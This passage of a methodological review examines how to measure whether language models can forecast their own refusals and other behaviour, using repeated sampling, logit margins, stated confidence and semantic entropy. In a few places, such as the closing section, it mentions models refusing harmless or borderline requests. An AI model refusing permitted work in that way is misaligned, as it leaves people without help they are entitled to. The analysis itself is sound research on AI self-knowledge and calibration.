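All four models' forecasts were least accurate on requests they refused in some phrasings but not others. GPT-5.2 had 75 such requests, and its percentages are consistent with 48 refused in one phrasing and 27 in two. These requests account for a quarter of its forecasts and 74 of its 100 errors. On the other 225 requests, 26 of its 675 forecasts were wrong.

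Gondil also reports that GPT-5.2's d′ fell by 71%, from 1.78 on requests with refusal rates of 0–20% to 0.51 on those with rates of 20–40%. But with three phrasings, any rate below 20% must be zero, so the lowest band contains no refusals and has no hit rate. The usual correction for extreme rates sets the missing hit rate to 0.5/1, or 50%. Since z(0.5) = 0, the 1.78 reflects only a false-alarm rate of about 4%. It is therefore not a meaningful baseline for the 0.51, which does measure how well GPT-5.2 separated refusals from answers among the 48 requests in the 20–40% band.

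The direction of the errors differed between models. Sonnet 4 wrongly forecast refusal 60 times and compliance only 3 times, and about 39 of these 63 errors were on requests that it granted in all three phrasings. This looks more like systematic bias than errors clustering near the boundary, although three runs are too few to tell how far those requests were from it. GPT-5.2's errors were more balanced, with 45 false forecasts of refusal and 55 of compliance.

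GPT-5.2's confidence ratings gave no useful warning of its errors. It gave the highest rating to 87% of its forecasts, including 80% of the wrong ones, so it was only a little more accurate at full confidence (90%) than below it (about 83%). Sonnet 4.5's ratings were more informative. Its forecasts were 98.3% accurate at full confidence and about 80% otherwise. Llama was less accurate when fully confident (76.3%) than overall.

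These results depend heavily on the definition of refusal. When Gondil counted only full refusals, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 56.8%, while Llama's barely changed. Sonnet and GPT-5.2 often declined one part of a request and helped with another, and the forecasting prompt didn't specify whether this counted as a refusal.

### Harm labels are a poor distance

Sonnet 4's errors peaked at "likely harmful" rather than "borderline" because it almost never refused the "borderline" requests. Even so, 27 of its 300 forecasts about the "borderline" requests were wrong, nearly all because it predicted a refusal that didn't happen. Always predicting compliance would have produced only one error. The forecasts may have depended more on how harmful a request looked than on what the model would do, since the model's own harm rating was the strongest predictor of errors (r = 0.27).

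Distance has to be measured for each request separately, because a group of requests can have a middling refusal rate even when the model always refuses some of them and never refuses others. Gondil takes the 57% refusal rate on "likely harmful" requests as a sign that Sonnet 4's behaviour there was uncertain. But the model had a mixed record on only 32 requests in the whole study, so at least 18 of the 50 "likely harmful" ones got the same result in all three phrasings.

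### Is the middle really empty?

Three runs can't produce a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, so the lack of requests in that range is no evidence for Gondil's conclusion that models are rarely in real doubt. The one exception, a question to Sonnet 4.5 about explosives, had a forecast accuracy of 50%. Three runs can't produce that figure either, so the question must have had an even number of usable runs.

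The counts alone would even fit a large group of uncertain requests. If GPT-5.2 had a 40% chance of refusing each time on 104 of the requests, about 45 of them would show one refusal in three and 30 would show two, close to the actual counts of 48 and 27. The counts could also arise without any randomness, if the wording determined every result.

The accuracy of the forecasts helps distinguish between these explanations. If all the mixed records came from requests with a constant refusal rate of 40%, the best forecast would always be compliance, and it would be right in only 53% of those runs. GPT-5.2 was right in 67%. So near-even chance probably doesn't explain all of its mixed records, and the wording may explain some of them.

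Studies with more runs per wording give a better estimate of how many cases lie in the middle. Larsen's figure of 7.9% is hard to use here because it rests on three labels. For example, it includes the prompt with 11 partial answers, even though the outright refusal rate there is only 10%. Larsen also pooled four temperatures, so these shares don't describe the model at any single setting.

Jordan took benchmark requests that a model had refused once, leaving out the most harmful ones, and ran each four more times. Depending on the model, only 1.9% to 15.0% of the requests gave mixed results. A request with a true refusal rate of one half would give mixed results 88% of the time, so few of these requests can have been that close to the boundary. Gondil's conclusion may therefore be right for requests of this kind, even though three runs were too few to establish it.

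Cases near the boundary can also differ from the rest in topic. In Larsen's data for Llama 3.1 8B, sampling consistency averaged 57% on 112 requests about copyrighted material and 99% on requests about self-harm. If the model's self-reports were worse near the boundary, it might just be bad at predicting how it handles copyright. The experimenter would need to compare near and far cases within the same topic.

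### The best possible forecast

Some errors near the boundary are unavoidable. Suppose the model refuses with probability p, and a forecaster predicts refusal with probability q. If the forecaster can't foresee the random draw, the forecast is right with probability

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

For a given p, this is a straight line in q, so its maximum is max(p, 1 − p), reached at q = 0 or q = 1. No predictor can do better, including the model itself. At p = 0.7, the best strategy is to always predict refusal, which is right 70% of the time. At p = 0.5, every strategy is right half the time.

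A model could predict refusal exactly as often as it refuses and still fall short of this ceiling. Suppose it forecasts by simulating a single run and reporting the outcome. It then predicts refusal with probability p, and its accuracy is p² + (1 − p)². At p = 0.7 that is 58%, 12 percentage points below the ceiling.

The ceiling changes how to read some older results. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Laine and colleagues in which models had to predict which of two equally applicable rules they would use. All the models did only slightly better than chance. This shows a lack of self-knowledge if each model consistently favoured one rule, but if a model used each rule about half the time, no forecaster could have beaten chance.

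The experimenter can separate avoidable errors from unavoidable ones by subtracting min(p, 1 − p) from the error rate on each case. She has to estimate p first, so the bias in sampling consistency affects the result. For a request whose true rate is one half, three runs give an estimated accuracy ceiling of 75% on average, when the real ceiling is 50%, and she would count some unavoidable errors as avoidable. At temperature 0, the same text nearly always gets the same result, so the ceiling is close to 100% and errors near the boundary are harder to attribute to randomness in sampling.

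### Scoring a reported rate

The experimenter can avoid most of this problem by changing the question. She could ask the model what it would do in most runs and compare its answer with what it does in the majority of many runs. Or she could ask how often it would refuse and compare its answer with the measured rate.

*Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, describes a test of the second kind for factual questions. The model states in advance how likely it is to answer a question correctly, and a proper scoring rule compares that estimate with the model's accuracy over repeated runs of the same question. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability.

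Squared error is one such rule. If the model reports a rate r, its true rate is p, and the experimenter measures a rate g from K runs, the expected squared error is

(r − p)² + p(1 − p)/K

Only the first term depends on the report; the second comes from the limited number of runs. With K = 1, a perfect report has an expected squared error of 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.05 at p = 0.95, so errors would seem to cluster near the boundary even for a model with perfect self-knowledge. With ten runs, the error at p = 0.5 falls to 0.025. If K is at least 2, the experimenter can also subtract g(1 − g)/(K − 1) from the squared error, which equals the second term on average.

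In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) score a reported probability as 1 − (r − g)², where r is the reported probability and g is the frequency observed over repeated runs. In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated a 92% chance that its code for a problem would call certain built-in functions. The code called them in one of five runs, so the report scored 0.48. Because a model whose behaviour hardly varies can score well by giving the same answer every time, they subtract the score of the best constant guess and call the difference skill.

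The leaderboard of 18 models covers nine kinds of question, some with yes-or-no or free-text answers. The highest average skill was 0.147, where zero means no better than a constant guess. The leaderboard used only one run per prompt, and the Anthropic and OpenAI reasoning models ran at temperature 1, so part of their shortfall on questions about rates is probably due to randomness that no report could have predicted.

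A yes-or-no question can miss how often a model's answer changes. In another example from Zeng and colleagues, they added a false remark to a simple arithmetic problem and asked three models whether the remark would change their answer. All three said no. The remark changed the answer in 9 of 10 runs for GPT-5.5, 10 of 10 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 of 10 for Opus 4.7. Opus was right when scored against the majority of runs, but it would have been well off if it had reported a rate of zero.

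The self-report can also vary from run to run. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) gave models ethical dilemmas with two options and ran each dilemma ten times with step-by-step reasoning. They also asked the models ten times, without reasoning, which option they would eventually choose. GPT-5.2's forecasts were closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers to the dilemmas were. Comparing the two measured rates avoids scoring a forecast against a single random result. However, the published averages don't separate out the dilemmas where the model chose each option about half the time, so we can't tell from them whether the forecasts were worse there.

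### Tests on newer models

Newer models have replaced all four that Gondil tested, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on the new ones. The leaderboard from Zeng and colleagues covers more recent models and includes questions about refusals, but it doesn't sort errors by distance from the boundary.

Jordan asked Claude Opus 5 to write questions that it would find hard to answer, then ran each one four times. Opus 5 refused 22.5% of them at least once. When GPT-5.6 wrote the questions instead, after seeing examples of what Opus 5 had and hadn't refused, the figure was 70.0%. Jordan concludes from this indirect evidence that models predict their own refusals poorly.

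That comparison is weaker than it looks. Only GPT-5.6 had real examples to work from, and when Jordan also required it to cover a wide range of subjects and accusations, its success rate dropped to 22.8%, almost the same as Opus 5's. Writing a question on the far side of a boundary is also a different task from judging which side a given question is on.

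## The gap between the model's two leading answers

Repeated sampling requires many runs for cases near the boundary and can't rank cases far from it. If the answer is a single token and the experimenter can see the model's logits, she can calculate the odds of each answer instead of estimating them by counting sampled answers.

### From margin to frequency

Suppose the model has to answer "yes" or "no", with logits a for "yes" and b for "no". The logit margin is m = a − b. It is positive when "yes" is ahead and zero when the two are tied. At temperature T, the share of "yes" among the runs that give either answer is

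p = exp(a/T) / [exp(a/T) + exp(b/T)]

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(a/T) gives

p = 1/(1 + exp(−m/T))

| Margin m | Share of "yes" at T = 1 | Share of "yes" at T = 0.5 | "No" answers expected in 1,000 runs at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 500 |
| 1 | 73% | 88% | 269 |
| 2 | 88% | 98% | 119 |
| 4 | 98% | 99.97% | 18 |
| 8 | 99.97% | over 99.99% | 0.3 |

One forward pass (a single computation over the prompt, with no text generated) can therefore replace many samples. A "yes" rate of 55% corresponds to a margin of 0.2, and sampling takes nearly 400 runs to distinguish that from a tie. The logits also distinguish a margin of 8 from one of 12, which 1,000 runs of each probably couldn't. Many researchers define the margin as the top logit minus the second, which is never negative, so an experimenter who uses that definition has to add a sign to show which answer leads.

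The formula assumes that the software samples from all the tokens. Many systems instead use top-p sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold (*The Dice Roll Method*, 2026). With two possible answers, a threshold of 90% and T = 1, the software never picks the second answer once the margin passes 2.2, although the formula still gives it nearly a 10% chance just above that margin.

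An experimenter with the model's weights can read every logit. Some commercial services return log-probabilities for the few most likely tokens, which are enough to calculate the margin at T = 1 because the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes how these values vary slightly between identical requests. They vary partly because a server processes several users' requests together. Very close to the boundary, this variation could change the sign of the margin, so averaging several readings is safer.

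If a service returns only the top five tokens, one of the two answers may be missing. The experimenter then knows only that the margin is at least the gap between the top token and the fifth. Treating that minimum as the actual margin would understate the margin in the clearest cases. If log-probabilities aren't available at all, she has to go back to sampling.

### Answers longer than one token

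A model can give the same answer in several ways. Suppose the next token is "No" with a probability of 40%, "Yes" with 35% and "yes" with 25%. "No" leads "Yes" by 0.13 logits, but the model answers yes 60% of the time. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) therefore sums each answer's probability over capitalised and lower-case versions, versions with and without a leading space, and, for Qwen models, Chinese equivalents.

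This is practical for "yes" and "no" but not for refusals. A refusal and an answer can both begin with "I can", and then the margin at the first token doesn't show which is coming. Multiplying the token probabilities of a whole refusal gives the probability of that wording, not the probability that the model will refuse. A refusal of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 80%, has a total probability of about 1%, and the model may have thousands of other ways to refuse.

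Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, discuss summing over all strings with the same meaning, but note that it isn't always clear which strings those are. If the possible answers are "heads" and "tails", for example, it is hard to say how much "probably heads" should count towards "heads". The margin is therefore usually easier to apply to a yes-or-no self-report than to the behaviour the report is about.

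In a longer text, the margin can also be small between two tokens that make no difference to the answer. In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) had five copies of a small Qwen model debate health policy with greedy decoding. They slightly altered the model's activation at one token and checked whether any of the next ten tokens changed. At least one did in 604 of 5,120 trials at tokens with a small margin, and none did in 2,560 trials at tokens with a large margin.

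They then followed 15 of the changes at small-margin tokens to the end of the debate. The later text differed every time, but the final decision changed in only three. So a small margin shows where the text could easily have been different, but the difference is usually in the wording and not the decision.

### Reasoning before the answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and random sampling during the reasoning can determine the answer. Suppose 60 of 100 reasoning texts end with a margin of +20 for "yes" and the other 40 with a margin of −20. The model says "yes" in 60% of runs, so it is close to the boundary, but in every run the final margin makes the answer look certain. The overall rate is the average of 1/(1 + exp(−mᵢ/T)) over the reasoning texts, where mᵢ is the final margin after text i. The experimenter has to sample many texts to estimate that average, so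 the margin no longer saves her much work.

A model can have a large margin for an answer it doesn't usually give. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) ran Qwen2.5-7B 64 times on each of 198 graduate-level, multiple-choice science questions. Many runs ended in an answer that differed from the model's most common answer to the same question. On the questions held back for the final test, these answers had a median margin of at least 20.4 nats (units of natural logarithm, the same units as m), or odds of more than 700 million to one.

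Averaging the model's uncertainty over the whole reply doesn't solve the problem. Bahuguna found that the replies averaged 602 tokens, only one of which was the answer, so this measure mostly reflected uncertainty about how to word the reasoning.

Reasoning before answering can make the final token uninformative, but it doesn't always. In *When Thinking Hurts*, Singal (2026) asked vision-language models 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a picture. Singal measured the entropy of the answer tokens, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability, and tested how well it separated false "yes" answers from true ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, entropy scored 0.899 for a Qwen model that answered directly, 0.492 for a version that reasoned first, and 0.716 for a GLM model that also reasoned first. The effect therefore seems to depend on how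 a model was trained.

An experimenter can also read the margin before the reasoning is complete. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) cuts off a model's reasoning after each step, adds "The answer is (", and reads the logits of the four options. Applied before any reasoning, this method measures the model's immediate answer, which may differ from its answer after reasoning.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports that in most reasoning texts, a single sentence moves the model to its final answer. For one Gemma 4 model, this often happened within the first quarter of the reasoning. A margin measured at the end of the reasoning can therefore come long after the runs diverged.

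### Other ways to express the gap

The probability gap is the top answer's probability minus the second's. With two possible answers it equals tanh(|m|/2T), so at T = 1, margins of 1, 2, 4 and 8 give gaps of 0.46, 0.76, 0.96 and 0.999. The gap ranks cases in the same order as the margin but compresses the differences between cases with large margins. This compression matters little to a researcher who wants to know how likely an answer is to be correct.

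Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, compared the probability gap and the top answer's probability as measures of confidence in factual statements. The gap was better calibrated for all the models in their main comparison. For Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy was 4.0 percentage points with the gap and 8.6 with the top probability. This may be partly because most of the models were overconfident, and subtracting the second probability always lowers the score. For most models, averaging the top probability over five phrasings of each statement gave even better calibration than the gap.

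The logit ratio is the second-highest logit divided by the highest. *MARS* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to speed up text generation in which a small model proposes tokens and a larger one checks them. If the larger model's second-ranked token has a logit more than 0.9 times that of its top token, *MARS* treats the two as tied and accepts either.

The ratio of the top two logits is a poor measure of distance for self-reports, because it depends on the size of the logits as well as the gap between them. Logits of 10 and 9 have the same ratio as logits of 30 and 27, but at temperature 1 the model picks the first answer over the second 73% of the time with the first pair and 95% with the second.

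Adding 10 to every logit would change the ratio without changing any probability.

For longer answers, researchers often use the difference in string log-probability between two complete texts, log P(S₁) − log P(S₂). A text's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Longer texts and rarer words lower this sum, so the comparison works best when the texts differ in only a word or two.

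### Margins across models and prompts

For single-token answers, a margin of 2 means the same sampling odds in any model at the same temperature. But models with the same margin can differ in how likely they are to be correct and in how large a change to the activations would reverse the answer.

Kieback, Amadasun and colleagues (2026), in *TASR*, show how much models can differ. They asked when a model that looks up information can stop searching. Their models answered factual questions in up to five rounds, receiving one more retrieved paragraph each time. Each reply gave a short answer and a confidence rating from 1 to 5, and the researchers measured the margin at the first token of the answer.

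On questions from large public collections, the average margin was 4.66 for Qwen 3.6, 3.71 for Devstral Small 2 and 9.50 for Gemma 4. Gemma had the largest margins but was the least accurate of the three. The researchers then used 100 questions per model to convert margins into estimated chances of being correct. Gemma's average estimate was the lowest, at 0.42, compared with 0.52 for Qwen and 0.49 for Devstral.

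Training can change the size of a model's margins without changing the information the model has. Wagner and Abend give the example of a biased coin. A model trained to imitate accurate records of the tosses should output "heads" as often as the coin lands heads. A model rewarded for correct predictions should output "heads" every time, even if the coin lands heads only slightly more often than tails. Both models might have the same information about the coin, but the second would have a much larger margin.

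The model's internal evidence can also be unbalanced when the gap is zero. *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026) describes models whose predictions collapse onto one label because of an offset in the output layer. Correcting the offset can show that the model had distinguished the cases. If an offset of 3 favours "no", the model still switches its answer at m = 0, but the evidence inside it is evenly balanced at m = −3. An experimenter should therefore put the boundary at zero to predict the model's answer, but may need to move it to measure the evidence behind that answer.

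### Stated confidence that hardly varies

Kieback and colleagues also compared the margin with the models' stated confidence. With the study's main prompt, the models gave the highest rating, 5, in 96.5% of rounds, while Qwen's margins on the 100 calibration questions ranged from about 0 to 14.9 nats. Those margins averaged 6.71 nats for correct answers and 3.96 for wrong ones.

The paper gives a separation of 0.07 nats for stated confidence and concludes that the margin separates the two classes about 40 times better. But stated confidence is rated on a scale from 1 to 5, not in nats, so the ratio compares different units. The Brier score, which is the average squared error of a probability forecast, is a fairer comparison. By that measure, the margin was clearly more useful, but by far less than a factor of 40. After calibration, the margin scored 0.199 and stated confidence 0.235, where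 lower is better and a forecast that ignored both would score 0.246.

The difference is mainly in resolution. If nearly every rating is 5, researchers can't use the ratings to rank the cases, however well they calibrate them. The prompt was partly responsible for the high share of 5s. When the models had to state their confidence before answering, that share fell to 62.7%, but the answers also became less accurate.

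The researchers scored both measures against the correct answers to factual questions and never asked a model about its margin, so these results don't show that the models misreported their own states. The average margin for wrong answers was 3.96. With only two possible first tokens and T = 1, a model with that margin would choose the same token 98% of the time. A rating of 5 might therefore have accurately reported how firmly the model favoured its answer, even when the answer was wrong.

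### Asking models about their own string probabilities

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared models' answers with the models' own probabilities. They needed the logits, so they tested open models, 21 in all, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Their first experiment used 1,048 pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. They took the difference between the two sentences' log-probabilities as the model's direct preference.

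They then asked the model about the same sentences in eight ways, such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?", with "1" or "2" as the answer. The reported preference was the margin between those two tokens. When a question showed both sentences, they averaged this margin over the two possible orders, which cancels any constant preference for one answer. If the model favours a sentence by m and the answer "1" by b, the two orders give m + b and m − b, which average to m.

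A match between a model's reported and direct preferences isn't enough to show self-knowledge, since any two models that have learned English grammar will agree on many sentences. So the researchers correlated each model's reported preferences with its own direct preferences and with those of every other model. If models had access to their own probabilities, a model's reports should match its own preferences better than those of a very similar model, such as one trained from a different random seed. For this test, the researchers kept only the 294 sentence pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed.

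With either method, all the models chose the grammatical sentence more often than chance, but the two methods often disagreed about individual pairs. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about 0.25. For example, if each method were right 85% of the time, they would agree on about 75% of pairs by chance, and a kappa of 0.25 would mean they agreed on about 81%.

The correlation between reported and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, even when both came from the same model. It was somewhat higher between similar models, but after the researchers adjusted for similarity, a model's reports matched the preferences of models from other families slightly better than they matched its own.

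Grammar may be a difficult subject for self-knowledge, so in the second experiment the researchers asked models which of two words better continued a text. They used 1,000 items from each of four sources: Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random sequences of words. Items from the last two sources have no correct answer, so shared knowledge could not easily produce a match. The researchers again found no advantage for a model's own reports.

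Song and colleagues' direct preference is a signed distance from the boundary where the two strings are equally probable. A correlation over all the items can't show whether the mismatches gather near that boundary, but an error curve could, counting a report as wrong when its sign is opposite to the direct preference's. Song and colleagues left out the sentence pairs on which nearly all the models agreed, which probably removed many of the cases furthest from the boundary and would tend to lower the correlations. This shouldn't favour other models over the model itself, though, because every comparison used the same pairs.

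A string's probability also depends on things that the question isn't about. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested newer models on sentences where the emphasis has to fall on the right word. When asked to choose between two sentences, Gemma 4 31B was right 95.3% of the time with the better of two prompts, well above its score from string probabilities. Pasternak suggests that models rarely add emphasis without being asked, which makes both sentences improbable and the difference between them less informative. Replacing the usual bold or italics with random symbols reduced accuracy more for string probabilities than for direct choices. So when a report and a string probability disagree, the report isn't necessarily wrong.

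Song and colleagues acknowledge that their result is null and that other models or settings might give a different one. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* cites this and related studies as evidence that models predict themselves better than they predict other models because they have access to their own learned concepts. Predicting themselves in this way doesn't require them to observe their own processing.

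The models in that study had no special training in reporting their probabilities. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained models to answer questions such as what probability they had given to the next token, which token came second, and how high the entropy was. Training changes a model's weights and therefore the correct answers, so Geiping took each correct answer from the same forward pass that the model was learning from. The models learned to answer many of these questions, but not all.

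Geiping also tested near-ties, using models that send each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. The models had learned to report which expert ranked highest. When two experts were nearly tied, rounding differences could change which one ranked first, depending on whether the software processed the text alone or in a batch. In these cases, the trained model still named one of the top two experts, but it picked the right one only about as often as chance. This is expected if errors cluster near a boundary, although the rounding difference may also be too small for later layers to detect.

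## Semantic entropy and what counts as a different answer

The logit margin works best when the answer is a single token. But a refusal can be worded in thousands of ways, and two responses that share few words may give the same answer. Semantic entropy handles this by grouping sampled answers by meaning and measuring how widely they spread over the groups.

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy, and *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) developed it further. Both groups wanted to catch false answers to factual questions, and they reasoned that a model that doesn't know the answer will tend to give a different one each time it is asked.

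### The algorithm

The experimenter samples several answers to one question, ten in most of Farquhar and colleagues' tests. A second model then checks pairs of answers for entailment, meaning that if one is true, the other must be true. Two answers go in the same group if each entails the other. The check includes the question, because "Paris" entails "The capital of France is Paris" only as an answer to a question about the capital of France.

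To save time, the algorithm compares each new answer with just one member of each existing group, and starts a new group if none of them match. It then estimates each group's probability pₖ. The original version adds up the probabilities of the texts in the group. A simpler version, for models that don't reveal their token probabilities, uses the group's share of the samples, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it worked about as well. The semantic entropy is

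H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Semantic entropy H, in nats, is zero when every answer has the same meaning and log K when the answers are spread evenly over K meanings.

In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model answers "Paris" with a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 nats if these count as three different answers, and 0.33 nats if the two Paris answers count as one.

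### Many meanings but one boundary

A self-report about refusal has one boundary, between refusing and answering, but semantic entropy also counts refusals with different meanings as different answers. Suppose a model refuses a request in all ten runs and cites five different reasons, twice each. The semantic entropy is log 5, or 1.61 nats, although no run crosses the refusal boundary. If the model instead refuses five times for the same reason and gives the same answer the other five times, the entropy is only log 2, or 0.69 nats, even though this case lies exactly on the boundary.

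| Ten runs of one request | Entropy, grouped by meaning | Entropy, grouped by refusal or compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 refusals, one reason | 0 | 0 |
| 10 refusals, five reasons, two each | 1.61 | 0 |
| 9 refusals, one reason; 1 answer | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 5 refusals, one reason; 5 identical answers | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 5 refusals, five reasons; 5 identical answers | 1.50 | 0.69 |

The total splits into parts. If p is the refusal rate,

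H(meaning) = H(refuse or comply) + p · H(meaning among refusals) + (1 − p) · H(meaning among compliances)

Only the first term concerns the boundary. The other two measure how varied the model's refusals and answers are, which might depend mostly on the topic or on how much the model writes.

The remedy is to group the responses by the property the self-report is about. For a question about refusal, this means one group for refusals and one for everything else. If p is the probability of refusal, the entropy is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is symmetric about p = 1/2 and decreases as p moves away from it. Ranking cases from highest to lowest entropy therefore gives the same order as ranking them from smallest to largest |p − 1/2|.

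With two groups, semantic entropy adds no information to the refusal rate, and it doesn't show which side of the boundary a case is on. Refusal rates of 10% and 90% both give 0.33 nats. If the experimenter plots errors against entropy, she can't tell a model that wrongly predicts refusal from one that wrongly predicts compliance. Entropy also changes little near the boundary. It falls only from 0.69 to 0.61 as the refusal rate rises from 50% to 70%, but from 0.33 to 0 as the rate rises from 90% to 100%.

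Even three groups can be too many. Larsen's copyright prompt, with 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 full answers, has an entropy of 1.00 nats over the three labels. The prompt with 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full answers has a similar entropy, 0.93 nats. But if partial answers count as compliance, the refusal rate is 50% for the copyright prompt and 10% for the other.

When the self-report is about a choice among several options, the natural groups are the options. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives an example in which five samples from a small Qwen model chose D, A, B, D and C, for an entropy of 1.92 bits, or 1.33 nats, although the entropy of the answer token was zero. The settings must have differed between the two measurements, because a token with zero entropy would come up in every sample.

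Entropy can be higher even when the leading option is further ahead. With shares of 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, as in that example, the leader is 20 points ahead. With shares of 50%, 50%, 0% and 0%, the top two options are tied, but the entropy is only 0.69 nats. If the self-report is about which option the model favours, the gap between the top two shares is a better measure of distance from the boundary.

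### Deciding which answers match

The right grouping depends on the question. Farquhar and colleagues describe a case where a model was asked when a broadcaster launched its digital service. Some sampled answers were "1998" and others were "1 October 1998". The algorithm put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable.

The grouping prompt in *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) would separate them by design, because it keeps apart answers that differ in date, number or specificity. For medical questions, *Calibrated?* (2026) instead groups answers that recommend the same class of drug, and it acknowledges that a set of answers can have several valid groupings. For a self-report, the boundary in the question narrows the choice of grouping, because a difference between two responses matters only if it could make the report true of one and false of the other.

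The model that compares the answers also makes mistakes. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested standard entailment models on pairs of correct answers in which one was much longer than the other, such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence naming Paris as the French capital. The average similarity was 0.29, where 1 means the same. Such a mistake can make a clear case look like a boundary case. Suppose a model refuses ten times, five times briefly and five times at length. If the entailment model splits the refusals by length, the entropy is 0.69 nats, the same as for five refusals and five answers.

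Comparing embeddings, which are vectors that represent the content of a text, tends to cause the opposite mistake of grouping answers that differ in meaning. When Hoche and colleagues changed only the key fact in an answer, a general-purpose embedding model gave the contradictory versions an average similarity of 0.91, so "I can help with that" and "I can't help with that" could easily end up in the same group.

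Hoche and colleagues chose these pairs to expose weaknesses, so ordinary samples may be easier. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generations by hand and found that their entailment check was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), entailment and embedding methods matched a human rater's groupings about equally well.

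Mistakes can also make the result depend on the order of the answers. Suppose the entailment model matches A with B and B with C, but not A with C. If A comes first, B joins it and C starts a new group. If B comes first, all three end up together.

Newer variants try to improve how answers are compared. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) attaches the question to each answer, then uses an embedding model trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes kernel language entropy, which replaces the groups with graded links, so a pair in which only one answer entails the other counts as a partial match.

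Hoche and colleagues trained a comparison model to treat all correct answers to a question as equivalent and to separate them from incorrect ones. Using it in existing methods improved the detection of wrong answers in 120 of 126 settings. The training needs questions with correct answers, and requests that a model might refuse don't have them. An experimenter who only needs to separate refusals from other responses doesn't have to compare meanings in general, but she still needs a reliable way to label refusals.

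### Answers that are wrong every time

Researchers usually judge semantic entropy by how well it separates wrong answers from right ones. The usual score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, so random guessing would score 0.5. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues reported an average of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy that ignores meaning.

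Recent comparisons are less favourable. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detection methods on four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On question answering, semantic entropy scored between 0.59 and 0.66. Perplexity, which needs only the token probabilities of a single response, did better on all four models, scoring between 0.67 and 0.76. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) found that on still smaller models, semantic entropy gave correct answers higher scores than incorrect ones, the reverse of what it should do.

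Scores can be low because a model may give the same wrong answer every time. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, which models often repeat with confidence. Ganesh and Shokri (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, conclude more generally that such methods detect consistency rather than correctness.

Darshan, A and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, counted these repeated errors. They asked four models each factual question three times and looked at the questions that a model got wrong every time. At least two of the three answers agreed on 16% to 77% of these, depending on the model and the questions. One model, for example, answered "baseball" all three times when asked which sport a footballer plays. Disagreement between samples was close to useless for detecting these repeated errors (0.34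 to 0.55), but it worked well when the wrong answers varied (0.80 to 0.96). Part of that gap is circular because the researchers had sorted the errors by agreement. Other measures of variation gave a smaller gap in the same direction.

Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, found that for about 12% of a Llama model's wrong answers on one set of questions, all ten samples were identical. They trained models to vary their answers more, which usually improved hallucination detection. Using this training for self-reports would defeat the purpose, because it could change the tendencies the experimenter wants to measure.

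In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) studied errors that build on earlier errors in the same response. Four Qwen3 models wrote long factual texts, and a version of Claude with web search checked each claim. A false claim made the next claim more likely to be false. False claims that directly followed another false claim were nearly four times as common as first false claims in a response, but their semantic entropy was 28 to 34% lower.

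Chakrabarti's grouping is close to the remedy described above. For each claim, an entailment model checked whether each of 25 responses to the same prompt supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither, and the entropy was calculated over those three groups. But entropy has no sign, which makes the result hard to interpret. If 24 responses repeat a false claim and one doesn't mention it, the entropy is 0.17 nats. If one response makes the claim and the other 24 don't mention it, the entropy is also 0.17. This is the 8B model's average for follow-on claims. The low scores could therefore mean that the model repeats these errors consistently, or that few other responses mention them. The comparison also leaves out true claims, so it doesn't measure how well semantic entropy would separate true claims from false ones at this stage of a response.

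An answer that is consistently wrong about the world can be the right answer to a question about the model's own behaviour. If the model says "baseball" every time it is asked for the footballer's sport, it is wrong about the footballer, but "baseball" is the correct answer to the question of how the model would respond. Similarly, a model that refuses a harmless request in all ten runs may be making a mistake, but it is still far from its refusal boundary. The experimenter wants to detect this low entropy in the behaviour.

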